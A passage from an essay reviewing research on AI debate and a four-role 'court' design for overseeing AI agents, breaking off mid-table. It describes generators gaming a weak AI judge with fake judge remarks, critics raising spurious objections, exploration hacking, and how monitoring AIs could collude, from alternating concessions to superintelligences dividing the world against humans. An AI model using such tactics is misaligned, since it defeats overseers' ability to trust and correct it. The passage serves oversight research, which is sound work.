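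*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) provides a better test of whether judging is easier than doing. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal used 976 competitive programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test. In a summary of the work, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, they explain that they could not have told whether the judge was right on the harder cases they care about, such as research proposals. A strong model, the proposer, solved each problem and argued for its solution. A second copy of the same model, the critic, agreed or disagreed and gave reasons. A weaker model then decided whether the solution was correct. In the four-role design, the proposer was both Agent and Defence, and the critic was the Police. Neither model had to defend an answer it considered wrong. This was also true of the consultant in the comparison condition, where the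 proposer argued for its own solution without a critic.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages a judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions. This makes it hard to do well by approving everything. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge that approves them all has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of only 41%, because it has found none of the incorrect ones.

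| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in the judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) |

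Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles on its own, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5%. But with a critic's help, Flash became much better at telling Pro's correct solutions from its incorrect ones. The judge did not need to be able to solve the puzzles itself, which is direct evidence against the regress objection, at least for tasks where one counterexample proves a solution wrong.

In the three successful pairings, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. For training, reducing wrong approvals is more valuable than reducing wrong rejections, because approving bad work teaches the Agent to produce more of it, while rejecting good work only withholds a reward. The critic helped by giving the judge something concrete to check, such as an input on which the program fails.

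According to Elasky and colleagues, the critic gave the judge an advantage it could use in the three successes but not in the two failures. To do so, the critic had to be better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge had to check what the critic told it. In the two failures, the critic was only about as good as the judge. Adding a Police can also make a Judge check less. Once a critic joined in, the judges in the two failures checked the solutions themselves less often, by tens of percentage points, and treated the critic's disagreement as testimony to summarise.

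Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. Both conditions held in the three pairings that succeeded, and neither held in the two that failed, so we can't tell from the experiment which condition matters more. The successful pairings were also the most capable ones. The results do suggest an easy precaution. Before relying on a court, a developer can run it on problems with known answers, see whether the Police beats the Judge, and read the transcripts to see whether the Judge checks anything.

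Rebuttals made no measurable difference to the judge, who did as well with only the solution and the critic's first response as with the whole exchange. Elasky and colleagues suggest a simpler sequence of answer, critique and verdict, which would leave out the Defence, but they leave open whether rebuttals are useful in training. Rebuttals may also be more useful against a Police that gains by convicting Agents, because it will have learned to press doubtful charges. The critic in this study was not trained to win and was free to agree with the proposer.

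The two studies are reasonably consistent. Debate helps when it points the judge to something the judge can check. In the debates of Carro and colleagues, the judge could check little, because both sides made claims about the world in a few hundred words and the judge could not look anything up. Human readers still benefited somewhat from these debates, but the models mostly compared the debaters' claims with what they had learned in training.

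### Rhetoric

People respond to more than evidence. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether tricks of presentation can change a verdict when the facts stay the same. They took four short detective stories with known culprits and had one AI accuse the culprit and another accuse an innocent suspect. They chose the innocent suspect whom readers of a mystery website most often thought guilty. A human judge who had not read the story had to decide from six speeches.

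In the manipulated versions, one side used one of four techniques. It returned to facts from the opening speeches to reinforce an early impression (anchoring), spoke at greater length, argued with logical fallacies, or used professional-sounding jargon. The side using the technique was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Each of 369 participants judged one debate and received a 50-cent bonus if they named the culprit.

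On average, the techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (uncertainty range 2.9 to 14.2 points). If judges would otherwise side with the truth 60% of the time, a liar using these techniques would reduce that to about 51%. A loss of 8.6 points would also have eliminated the human judges' entire advantage over guessing in the experiment by Carro and colleagues. Estimates for single techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone, so these data don't show whether jargon is more dangerous than length.

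The word "compromised" in the title is too strong for this evidence. Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if it had swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none the other way, and they regenerated the rest. The 8.6-point figure therefore covers only rhetoric that had already worked on at least one AI judge, and the average attempt would probably have less effect. But a debater that learns by winning would select its rhetoric in a similar way, so the filtered figure may be more realistic for a system trained against a judge.

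The other reason is that the opponent had no chance to respond to the rewritten speeches. Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's speeches but left the other side's as they were, so the opponent was still answering the original, honest version of the argument. It could not point out that its rival had committed a fallacy or hidden a weak point in legal language. The case for debate is that the opponent has a motive to point out such things. The experiment shows that human judges do not reliably see through these techniques unaided. It leaves open whether they would after hearing an objection, and what happens when both sides use the same tricks.

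### One judge or several

Random errors and shared errors call for different remedies. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the British government's AI Security Institute, identifies systematic human error as a weak point of debate and treats judge training as one of the choices a protocol's designer has to make. Adding more judges is the obvious first step, and an old mathematical result shows when it works.

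In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet considered jurors who vote independently and are each right more often than wrong. If each juror is right 57.6% of the time, the majority of three is right about 61% of the time and the majority of seven about 66%, and a developer who wants 90% accuracy needs about 70 jurors. But if a question touches on a common misconception and each juror has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority of three is right 35% of the time and the majority of seven only 29%. Larger juries give more consistent verdicts in both cases, even though they are less accurate in the second.

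Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata discuss this problem in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026). According to Carro and colleagues' summary, a diverse jury may reduce the danger from systematic errors because its members are less likely to share the same misconception, but enlarging a jury whose members share a bias does not help. They leave open, among other questions, whether jurors should talk to each other, how much weight their confidence should carry, and whether to mix people with AIs.

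Carro and colleagues have early results on group verdicts, which they calculated by combining verdicts people had given individually, not by running a separate voting experiment. The accuracy of a simple majority vote rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When each vote was weighted by the voter's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest of any arrangement they tried with human judges.

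Most of that gain of nearly 20 points came from the debate. Individual participants in these data were right 61.3% of the time after reading it. A simple vote added about one point to that, and weighted voting added about four. Three jurors of that quality with independent errors would reach about 67%. Weighting plausibly helps because confident verdicts were more often right, but it is also easy to attack, since a debater could try to make the people it has misled feel confident.

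Discussion did not help. Accuracy was 63.0% just before participants talked in small groups for a few minutes, and 62.2% after. In another arrangement, each participant deliberated with two AI models that argued for opposite statements. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, an increase that could be chance.

That last arrangement is probably closer to what a busy developer would do, since a human Judge with too many cases will want an AI to summarise them. The developer then has to trust that AI as well, which brings back part of the regress. Courts are also tempted to use AI this way. In *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges “too persuadable”*, Legal Futures quotes Dr Suttle's warning that a model used only for research and case analysis still shapes people's decisions.

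Juries of AI models behaved worse than human juries. In the main experiments, Carro and colleagues put three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on a panel and instructed a bare majority to hold either the true or the false belief. Judges in the minority switched sides much more often than those in the majority. In panels of three, 25% of minority judges switched during discussion, compared with 8% of majority judges. When the panel had to reach a consensus, 54% of minority judges switched.

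In panels of identical models, minority judges with the right answer abandoned it 26% of the time, while those with the wrong answer corrected it only 18% of the time, even though the first group had reported more confidence. Requiring a consensus lowered overall accuracy from 49% to 44%. Most of the loss came from panels where the majority had been right at first, whose accuracy fell from 93% to 82%. Carro and colleagues think this may challenge the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But these judges were talking among themselves and had no reward for exposing an error.

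Mixed panels did better. With seven judges drawn from five different models and given different demographic descriptions, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%, and the mistaken minority now gave way more often. The experiment varied the models and the descriptions together, so it is unclear which helped. Carro and colleagues also did not test plain voting in mixed panels, the natural comparison. Going from three judges to seven brought no reliable gain in any arrangement.

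Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) found in *SLMJURY* that a jury adds little when strong judges make the same mistakes. They tested 16 small language models, none with more than 14 billion parameters. Each model made 64,824 judgments about whether a student model's answer to a question in mathematics, science or general reasoning was correct. The best single judge, Microsoft's Phi-4, was right 89.55% of the time. The best of the ten possible three-model juries drawn from the top five judges was right 89.61% of the time.

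Three judges at that level with independent errors would reach about 97%. The actual gain was 0.06 percentage points, so the judges must have failed on nearly the same questions. All five judges came from two model families, Phi-4 and Qwen 3, which probably explains some of the overlap. Letting judges criticise one another's verdicts over several rounds made them less accurate in every version Laddha and colleagues tried.

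These judges also had an easier job than the Judge in a court, because they could see the reference answer and mostly had to compare two results. Overlapping errors on such a simple task are a bad sign for contested cases, where there is no reference answer and the models must rely on what they learned from much the same data. A developer who wants a jury should therefore measure how often its members fail together, which their individual scores don't show.

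Averages also understate the danger from an AI that can choose what to claim. Such an AI would look for claims that the whole jury gets wrong, and it would need only a few. In all these experiments the researchers picked the questions, and Carro and colleagues also assigned the answers in their debates. Voudouris and his co-authors argue that juries should be judged by their performance on the claims an AI would seek out, and Carro and colleagues accept that their experiment could not measure this. Training gives debaters many chances to find such claims, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from a team at Google DeepMind, examines what debaters learn when the judge is an AI.

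## Training the roles against each other

If a Judge gets one case wrong, the harm may end with that case, but once verdicts become training rewards, the other systems can learn to exploit any mistake the Judge makes repeatedly. Suppose the Judge is more likely to accept a solution that ends with "I have checked this twice". An Agent that sometimes writes this sentence will score higher when it does, so training makes the sentence more common, whether or not the Agent has checked anything.

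Such tricks may also be easier to learn than honest skills. Zachary Kenton, Lili Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind found signs of this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI Judge's verdicts serve as rewards. When the team cut the training set to a fifth of its size, skill at convincing the Judge still carried over to new problems better than skill at mathematics did. This may be because a Judge makes the same errors on many kinds of question, while a mathematical technique helps with only some.

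### One model as Agent and Police

The experiment used competition-style mathematics problems with known answers. The team kept the answers out of the debate training and used them only for measurement. A single model, of the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, played two roles: a generator that solved a problem, and a critic that read the solution and argued against it, usually within 50, 100 or 150 words depending on the run. The generator corresponds to the Agent and the critic to the Police. Both could reason privately before writing the text that the other side and the Judge would see.

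The Judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that was not changed during training. On its own, it solved about 67% of the problems set aside for testing. The model in training started slightly below that level but soon overtook it, and from then on a weaker model was supervising a stronger one.

The Judge read the problem, the solution and the criticism, and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The generator's reward was the share of votes in its favour, r, and the critic's was 1 − r, so six favourable votes gave the generator 0.75 and the critic 0.25. This makes the game constant-sum, apart from penalties for breaking the word limit or the required format. About half of the attempts in each batch trained the model as generator and half as critic.

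For comparison, the team trained a generator on the Judge's verdicts without any critic, and another on the true answers.

| Source of the generator's reward | Highest accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|
| The Judge alone | 72.6% |
| The Judge, after reading a critic | 74.7% |
| The true answers | 77.3% |

Adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between using the Judge alone and using the true answers. That gain is only two percentage points, and it comes from four runs with a critic, three without and one with the true answers. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent evidence.

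### Why a steady Judge is worth more than two points

Without a critic, accuracy rose and then fell, while the Judge's approval kept rising. The generator had learned to insert remarks written as if by the Judge or an opponent. About 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such remarks, and later nearly all did. The generator also used an authoritative tone and declared problems flawed. The Judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

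To measure how well the Judge was doing, the team compared its verdicts with the true answers. Let a be the number of right solutions it accepts, b the wrong ones it rejects, c the wrong ones it accepts and d the right ones it rejects. The Matthews correlation coefficient is

(ab − cd) / √((a + c)(a + d)(b + c)(b + d)).

The Judge's score is 1 if every verdict is right and about 0 if the verdicts are no better than guesses. If 70 of 100 solutions are right, a Judge that accepts 63 of those and 6 of the wrong ones scores 0.69. If the generator then learns to sound more convincing without solving any more problems, the Judge might accept 69 right solutions and 27 wrong ones. The generator's average reward would rise from 0.69 to 0.96, but the Judge's score would drop to 0.20.

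In the experiment, this score declined steadily when the Judge worked alone. With a critic, it held up for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak. Kenton and colleagues consider this stability more important than the higher peak. A developer who had an answer key would train on it directly, so a Judge is needed only when there isn't one. Without an answer key, the developer cannot see accuracy start to fall, and the rising reward would make training look successful. The developer could stop at the peak only by luck, so a method that keeps accuracy near its peak is much more useful than one that reaches a peak and then declines.

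Some of this stability may come from slower learning. To keep the two-player training steady, the team cut the learning rate to a quarter, so each round changed the model less, and gave the generator only half of each batch. A slower learner would take longer to find the Judge's weaknesses even without an opponent. The higher peak and the long plateau suggest that the critic did more than delay the problem, but a run without a critic at the same slow pace would have tested this better.

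The team also looked for the cycle between honesty and lying that Irving and colleagues feared. It matched generators from one stage of training with critics from slightly earlier or later stages. The generator improved for roughly the first 40% of training and the critic for the first 25%. After that, their win rates were fairly stable, with no clear cycles.

The team also tested the Defence with a weakened Judge, which had its private reasoning switched off and had to keep its verdicts under 50 words. This Judge was least reliable when it saw only the solution, better when it also saw a criticism, and best when the generator could answer the criticism. With the rebuttal, it was nearly as accurate as the normal Judge was with a criticism but no rebuttal. Rebuttals did not help the normal Judge, which agrees with what Elasky and colleagues found without training.

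The transcripts suggest why the weaker Judge benefited. When the generator could not reply, the critic mostly invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem, and the Judge was easily swayed. When the generator could reply, the Judge paid more attention to the mathematics, even though the generator's rebuttals were full of capital letters and accusations. A developer with a capable Judge might therefore leave out the Defence to save computing time, but a weak Judge seems to need one once the Police has learned to win.

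Rewards also overrode instructions. In one set of runs, the team told the generator to give wrong answers. At first it obeyed, sometimes so clumsily that it mentioned the instruction in its solution. Later in training, it ignored the instruction and solved the problems, with about the same peak accuracy as usual. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test, because an instruction is much easier to override than a habit of deception acquired in earlier training.

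### A prosecutor who always wins

In early runs without a word limit, the judge tended to favour whoever wrote more. The critic learned to exploit this, and its arguments grew longer until it won almost every case. According to the team's post about the study, the generator's accuracy then collapsed.

A critic that gets every solution rejected is no use for training, because the generator then earns nothing for right or wrong solutions and has no reason to prefer the right ones. The rewards in this experiment also gave the critic no reason to avoid false objections. In the scheme worked out earlier for the Police, a failed accusation loses points, but here the critic received 1 − r whatever it wrote. If it conceded that a solution was right, it would probably get close to zero, and a false objection could hardly score lower.

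As a result, the critic rarely conceded by the end of training, although its standard instructions were to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. It had often done so early on. Critics instructed to make the strongest case against every solution ended up behaving the same way. Even under the 100-word limit, they mixed real objections, such as skipped steps, with quibbles about whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. With a 150-word limit, they became more aggressive and sometimes dominated, though accuracy remained stable.

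The DeepMind team accepts that the critic may lie, so long as the generator learns to produce solutions that survive its attacks, because the team discards the critic after training and keeps only the generator's first answer. The post compares the critic to a defence lawyer who argues a client's case regardless of guilt, though a zealous prosecutor would be a closer match, since the critic always attacks. Lying is a more serious problem in the four-role design, because its Police remains in use after training. A Police that had learned to bluff would keep bringing false charges against outputs that people were waiting to use.

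The word limit that stops the Police from overwhelming the Judge can also stop it from explaining a complicated fault. In the working-day example, the Police needs only a few words to quote the edited test and the sentence of the specification that it contradicts. A fault that arises from the way five files interact might take several hundred. If the limit is too short for that explanation, training would reward the Agent for faults that take long to explain. But Kenton and colleagues believe that, with current models, debate training will probably lead the players to exploit the Judge unless developers restrict them in some way.

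The critic had more trouble persuading the Judge than finding errors. In a separate test, the team froze the generator and trained only the critic, this time using the true answers. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the Judge to the true verdict. The Judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too resistant to changing its initial judgment. In either case, improving the critic would have limited benefit without a better Judge.

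Simpler remedies did not work. Asking the Judge to choose the better of two solutions led to faster exploitation, and making the generator write in short numbered steps lowered accuracy. In preliminary runs, a critic that did not learn alongside the generator did no better than no critic, so an Agent that keeps learning seems to need a Police that learns too.

### Rising accuracy with a failing Judge

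Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time. They also trained a generator and a critic on mathematics problems with a weaker AI Judge, and the generator's accuracy rose. But the critic learned to exploit the Judge with spurious objections, and this got worse as training went on. Kenton and colleagues discuss the contrast between the two experiments.

A generator can improve while its Judge gets worse, and a weak Judge can be useful in training, because right solutions only need to earn more reward on average than wrong ones. A Judge that accepts 30% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones judges badly, but right solutions still earn three times as much reward on average.

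Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind cite task difficulty as a key difference between the two experiments. In the other experiment, Qwen3-30B-A3B could already solve most of its problems, which came from an easier collection called MATH, and was already good at judging solutions. Kenton and colleagues think this led Wells and colleagues to handicap the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The DeepMind model still had much room to improve in both roles.

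This explanation is plausible. If 95% of solutions are correct, a critic that raises only real errors can win at most about 5% of its cases, so to win more it must get correct solutions rejected. If 75% are correct, an honest critic can win up to 25%. By this reasoning, the Police would become less honest as the Agent became more honest, which would be a serious flaw in a court meant to make misconduct rare. But the two experiments also used different models and training methods, and nobody has yet isolated the effect of difficulty. The results also differ less than the titles and headlines suggest, since critics learned to raise spurious objections in both experiments.

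### Judges that learn as well

An alternative to limiting the critic is to train the Judge. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021), Anil, Zhang and colleagues had a "prover" argue for one answer, whether or not it was right, while a weaker "verifier" learned when to believe it. They proved that if the verifier commits to a strategy before it sees the problem, and the prover adapts to that strategy, every equilibrium is a reliable way of checking proofs. They also proved that if the prover has to commit first, its best strategy is to send messages that reveal nothing.

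In one test, the verifier had to find a small plus sign in an image and report its colour, but could look at only part of the image. The prover told it where to look. A verifier trained against a partisan prover remained almost impossible to fool, even when the researchers froze the verifier and trained the prover further, but one trained with a fully cooperative prover was easily deceived. A Judge that had met only honest advocates would presumably be easy to deceive too.

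Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried the idea at OpenAI on school mathematics with models from the GPT-4 family. They told one model to be either "helpful" or "sneaky" and rewarded it for convincing right solutions when helpful and convincing wrong ones when sneaky. After each round, they trained a new verifier on examples that included the model's latest deceptive solutions. The verifiers became harder to fool, and people with 45 seconds per solution got better at judging the helpful model's work. A model trained only to get the right answer solved more problems, but its solutions became largely unintelligible.

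The roles need to be balanced in ability as well as in rewards. Training worked when the verifier's initial training had used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and with equal power the verifier did not become more robust, perhaps because the sneaky model could predict the verifier's mistakes too easily.

Retraining the Judge in this way requires knowing which solutions are right. *Debate Training* froze its Judge because it was meant to represent cases where nobody knows. An intermediate option is to train the Judge on human verdicts, as *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) did for arguments about reading comprehension. Before that training, its GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, even though the consultant was equally likely to be right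 or wrong. But a Judge trained on human verdicts can also learn people's systematic errors.

### What would have to be true for debate to produce honesty

A better score in mathematics does not establish that a system is honest. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what else a developer would have to show. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. This one concerns an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The paper defines honesty as giving correct answers, and its argument depends on four claims.

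| What must hold | What the training experiments show |
|---|---|
| Training brings both debaters close to their best strategies | Win rates levelled off without clear cycles, but the experiments did not test for models that hold back |
| Debaters who play this way are rarely wrong | A quarter of the answers were still wrong, and critics learned to exploit the Judge |
| The error rate does not grow while people use the system | Accuracy held up over long training on similar problems, but there was no test on new kinds of work |
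| The remaining errors cannot add up to serious harm | Nothing, because this depends on the setting |

The first claim could fail through "exploration hacking", in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training cannot reinforce them. A critic might never raise its best objections, and the Judge would rule without them. Win rates would still look stable. Buhl and colleagues call this a major gap and know of no robust way to rule it out. They suggest, among other things, freezing the generator and continuing to train the critic, to see whether the critic's win rate suddenly rises.

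The second claim requires a debate whose rules favour the truth, a Judge without serious systematic errors, and arguments that do not collapse when small doubts arise about their parts. Buhl and colleagues had in mind prover-estimator debate, which is meant to defeat arguments whose flaws nobody can find. The DeepMind experiment used a single criticism with at most one reply, so it hardly tests whether debate can do this. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models on the prover-estimator version. They took care to match the rewards to the theory, but they present the outcome as a case of misaligned incentives.

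The evidence on the Judge's errors is more direct and partly supports the claim. A critic kept the Judge reliable for longer, but it also became a new source of errors. About 25% of the answers were wrong. Many of these errors must reflect limited ability, because training on the true answers still left almost 23% wrong. Under the sketch's definition, they all still count against honesty.

For the third claim, Buhl and colleagues would continue debate training for as long as the system was in use, with a debate about every answer and action. The stability found by the DeepMind team matters most here, because prolonged training with a lone Judge made the generator less accurate. Continuing that training during use would have raised the error rate it was meant to control.

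The fourth claim limits where a developer could rely on the argument. In the sketch, the AI works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, sends out a research paper, and is then reset. Buhl and colleagues treat every error as if the system had chosen it to do harm, and argue that sabotage would take many such errors. Suppose sabotage takes 20 bad actions and a session has 1,000 actions. An error rate of 1% would allow about 10 bad actions on average, which is fewer than needed, while a rate of 25% would allow about 250. If a single action could be disastrous, neither rate would be acceptable.

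Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes safety cases for AI alignment more broadly because they tend to justify a finished system, whereas safety cases in older safety-critical industries guide decisions about hazards throughout a system's life. The debate sketch at least identifies problems for researchers to solve before anyone builds the system.

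Mathematics also differs from the work a court would have to police. Every problem had a known answer, so the team could see that its Judge was failing. If a coding agent is accused of taking an unreasonable shortcut, there may be no known answer to check the Judge against, and Kenton and colleagues warn that persuasive but wrong arguments may be much harder to spot in such cases. For these tasks, they suggest using a more powerful AI judge, kept out of training, as a stand-in for the truth. This would not reveal errors that the two judges share.

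Some kinds of misconduct could be easier to judge than mathematics, however. The Judge in this experiment had to decide whether the final answer was right, so it might have to solve the problem itself even after a flaw in the reasoning was proven. If the charge is that an Agent altered a test without permission, the Judge needs to see only one such change. The DeepMind post gives the example of an agent that modifies its tests, which debate might catch in training before the habit spreads to other work. The experiments have not yet included such an agent.

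## Why the components might collude, and the case that they need not

The critics in the training experiments did harm by attacking too much, whereas a Police that colludes does harm by letting misconduct pass. Arne B thought the opposed rewards ruled this out. A reader commenting on *A Proposal for AI Alignment* suggested checking every possible outcome for one that suits everybody. With the payoffs assumed earlier for the Police and the Defence, an arrangement that suits both is easy to find.

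### Taking turns to concede

Suppose the Police and the Defence file their verdicts on the Agent at the same time. If both say "guilty", the Defence has conceded, and if both say "innocent", the Police has. As before, whoever concedes gets 0 and the other side gets 1. If the case goes to court, the winner gains a point and the loser loses one.

Now suppose most cases are close, so that each side has an even chance in court. Each side averages 0 if they contest every case, but 1/2 a point per case if they take turns conceding, since each then gets a point in every second case. The verdicts then depend on whose turn it is to concede, not on the Agent's behaviour. An Agent that falsified a test may go unpunished while a careful one loses reward, and neither case reaches the Judge because the two sides never disagree.

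A strong case might tempt one side to break the arrangement. Say it is the Police's turn to concede, but it has found good evidence and has a 90% chance of winning. Accusing the Agent would earn it 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points on average. After that, however, the Defence would stop conceding, and the Police would average nothing from later cases. If it concedes as agreed, it gets 0 now, 1 in the next case, 0 in the one after that, and so on. Let δ (delta) be the weight it gives to the next case relative to the present one, so that a point two cases ahead counts δ². The Police does better to concede if

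δ + δ³ + δ⁵ + … = δ/(1 − δ²) ≥ 0.8,

which is true when δ is about 0.55 or more. Even a Police that is certain of winning should concede if δ is at least 0.62, so the arrangement does not require much patience.

Taking turns gains the two sides nothing when both can see who would win, because the weaker side would concede honestly anyway and the combined score would be the same. This kind of collusion helps them only in doubtful cases, where a Judge is most needed.

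Taking a full point from whichever side concedes would make the game between the Police and the Defence constant-sum. Every case would total zero, so the two sides would gain nothing by taking turns to concede. But a side with only a 10% chance of winning averages −0.8 in court, which is better than the −1 it would get for conceding. Both sides would therefore contest every case, however hopeless, and the Judge would have to hear them all. Any smaller penalty makes conceding better than losing in court, which persuades the sides to concede only their weakest cases but also lets them profit from taking turns. If conceding loses half a point, for example, a side concedes when its chance of winning is below 25%, and taking turns earns each side an average of a quarter of a point per case.

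A developer could instead have the Judge review a random sample of the agreed cases and fine both sides for wrong verdicts. When cases are even, taking turns gets half of them wrong. If the Judge reviews one case in 20 and the fine is 20 points, each side loses half a point per case on average, which cancels its gain from colluding. But this gives the Judge more work, and systems that learn only from experience respond poorly to rare, heavy fines.

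The two sides could take turns without exchanging messages by relying on any feature of the case that both can see, such as whether the changed file has an odd or even number of lines. Whether they would learn to do this depends on how the developer trains them. If the training algorithm credits each verdict only with the points from that case, δ is in effect zero, and a Police with a 90% chance of winning will accuse. Taking turns could then survive only in cases so even that neither side expects to gain from a trial. If the algorithm instead credits each verdict with the points from a long run of cases, it trains the two sides to be patient, which makes taking turns much easier to sustain.

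### Interests outside the court

The design as described so far assumes that the Police and the Defence want only points. (An AI "wants" something here only in the sense that it tends to choose actions that bring it about.) Eliezer Yudkowsky expects that sufficiently advanced systems will want other things, which will give them a reason to cooperate however the developer sets the points. He argues this in *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. Arne B had read the list and saw no sign that the four-role design shared the faults of its "unworkable schemes", but points 34 and 35 under that heading are objections to designs of this kind.

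In point 34, Yudkowsky imagines 20 superintelligences, AIs far more capable than people, living alongside humanity. Each has its own utility function, which measures how much it values every possible outcome. He thinks the natural equilibrium is for the 20 to cooperate with one another and leave humanity out. They don't need to share any goals, as long as some division of the world is better for each of them than what people would allow it. People cannot join the bargain because they cannot reason reliably about a superintelligence's code, so they cannot tell whether it will keep its promises.

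In the example under point 35, an AI that secretly wants to make paperclips checks designs for microscopic machines. The designer is another AI, which secretly wants to make staples. The designer does not know what the checker wants, but it can commit itself to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves its designs. A checker that can verify this commitment has a reason to approve them. Yudkowsky also gives a version without such commitments, in which the designer hides a program for a new superintelligence in the design. The checker is clever enough to see that the new system would divide the universe between the two AIs.

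Such an offer is hard to outbid. Suppose, for illustration, that the checker would get 1% of everything it could ever want for reporting the plot, while joining the plot would give it a 10% chance of getting half. Joining is then worth 5% in expectation, so the checker does better to keep quiet.

If the two had exactly opposite goals, no bargain could suit both. If the checker wanted as few staples as possible, for example, every staple the designer gained would be a loss to the checker. The four-role design tries to create this situation with opposed rewards. Reversing the sign of a reward is easy, but *AGI Ruin* argues that training on a reward does not reliably produce a system that pursues that reward. Natural selection favoured humans who left many descendants, yet humans invented contraception. Similarly, training could produce a Police that is very good at convicting Agents but wants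 something unrelated, which the Defence might help it get.

The website of If Anyone Builds It compares the plan to a city of sociopaths with a few children in charge. The sociopaths start out in warring factions, and the children keep a chest of treasure to reward anyone who informs on a plot. This can last only until the sociopaths can take the chest. Similarly, a developer can reward and punish AI systems only while it controls the computers they run on. The website predicts that the danger will peak when people are close to using AIs to build a superintelligence that serves humanity, because the other AIs would then be about to lose their last chance at the universe's resources. If so, a court could work very well until then and still fail when it was most needed.

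In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, another page on the site, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why AIs might be able to trust each other. They could inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves so that their honesty was easy to verify, or jointly supervise the building of a third AI to represent them both. A human invited to help supervise could not tell a fair design from one that would cheat people. An AI that betrayed humans would not necessarily look untrustworthy to other AIs, just as a farmer who takes eggs from his own hens does not look like a thief to his neighbours. Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know that there will be several comparable AIs, and think a single system might come to dominate, leaving no rival to play it off against.

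*A Common Sense Case for Mutually Misaligned AGIs Allying* starts from a world with many roughly equal AGIs (artificial general intelligences, which can do most kinds of intellectual work), so its argument does not depend on one system suddenly leaping ahead. A reader of the post compared humans to the leader of a developing country who tries to play two rival industrial powers off against each other. The two powers understand each other better than the leader understands either, and soon see through the scheme. But weak states have sometimes played stronger ones off against each other for a long time. Siam, for example, stayed independent between the British and French empires, although it lost territory to both. The analogy suggests that the human position is precarious, but it does not show that the rivals will always unite.

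### Whether rival AIs have anything to share

Commenters debating Drexler's views on collusion disagreed about whether two powerful AIs with different goals would be in a constant-sum game, where whatever one gains the other loses. One argued that they would, because only one system can control the universe in the long run, so any alliance between them would be temporary. Another replied that this leaves out the possibility that people shut both systems down.

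| Outcome | First AI | Second AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first AI takes everything | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The second AI takes everything | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| People shut both down | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third total differs from the others, so the game is not constant-sum. Both AIs would rather defeat the humans and toss a coin for the universe, worth 1/2 to each, than be shut down. If the game were constant-sum, each would dislike the other's victory as much as it liked its own. The coin toss would then be worth no more than a shutdown, and neither would have a reason to take part.

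The first commenter answered that humanity belongs in the table as a third player. Someone then always ends up in control, the payoffs always add up to 1, and an AI is as likely to ally with the humans as with the other AI. The original claim still fails, because two players in a three-player constant-sum game can gain together at the third's expense. But the payoffs alone don't determine which two will join forces. That depends on who can make promises the others will believe, which Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to be much better at, and on whether some AIs care about people at least somewhat. The first commenter thought some would, and that they could form their own alliance that included humanity.

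The same reasoning applies to the repaired court, where conceding means losing a point. The Police and the Defence are in a constant-sum game if they care only about points. If they also care whether the developer replaces them both, they have a shared interest that no choice of points for winning and losing cases can remove.

### How a designer might keep AIs from colluding

Drexler replies that collusion takes a lot of organising and that designers can make it very difficult. The participants must have aims that a joint plan could serve, know about one another, exchange information, remember what they have agreed, and expect the others to keep to it. Human conspirators can usually arrange all this in private, but an AI system receives only the inputs that people allow it, and people can erase its memory after every task. Drexler also has less to prove than his critics, who claim that advanced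 AIs will collude under any arrangement. He needs only one useful arrangement in which they don't.

*AI Safety Without Trusting AI* lists six conditions that make collusion easier and six opposite ones that make it harder. The last column compares them with the four-role design.

| Easier to collude | Harder to collude | The four-role design |
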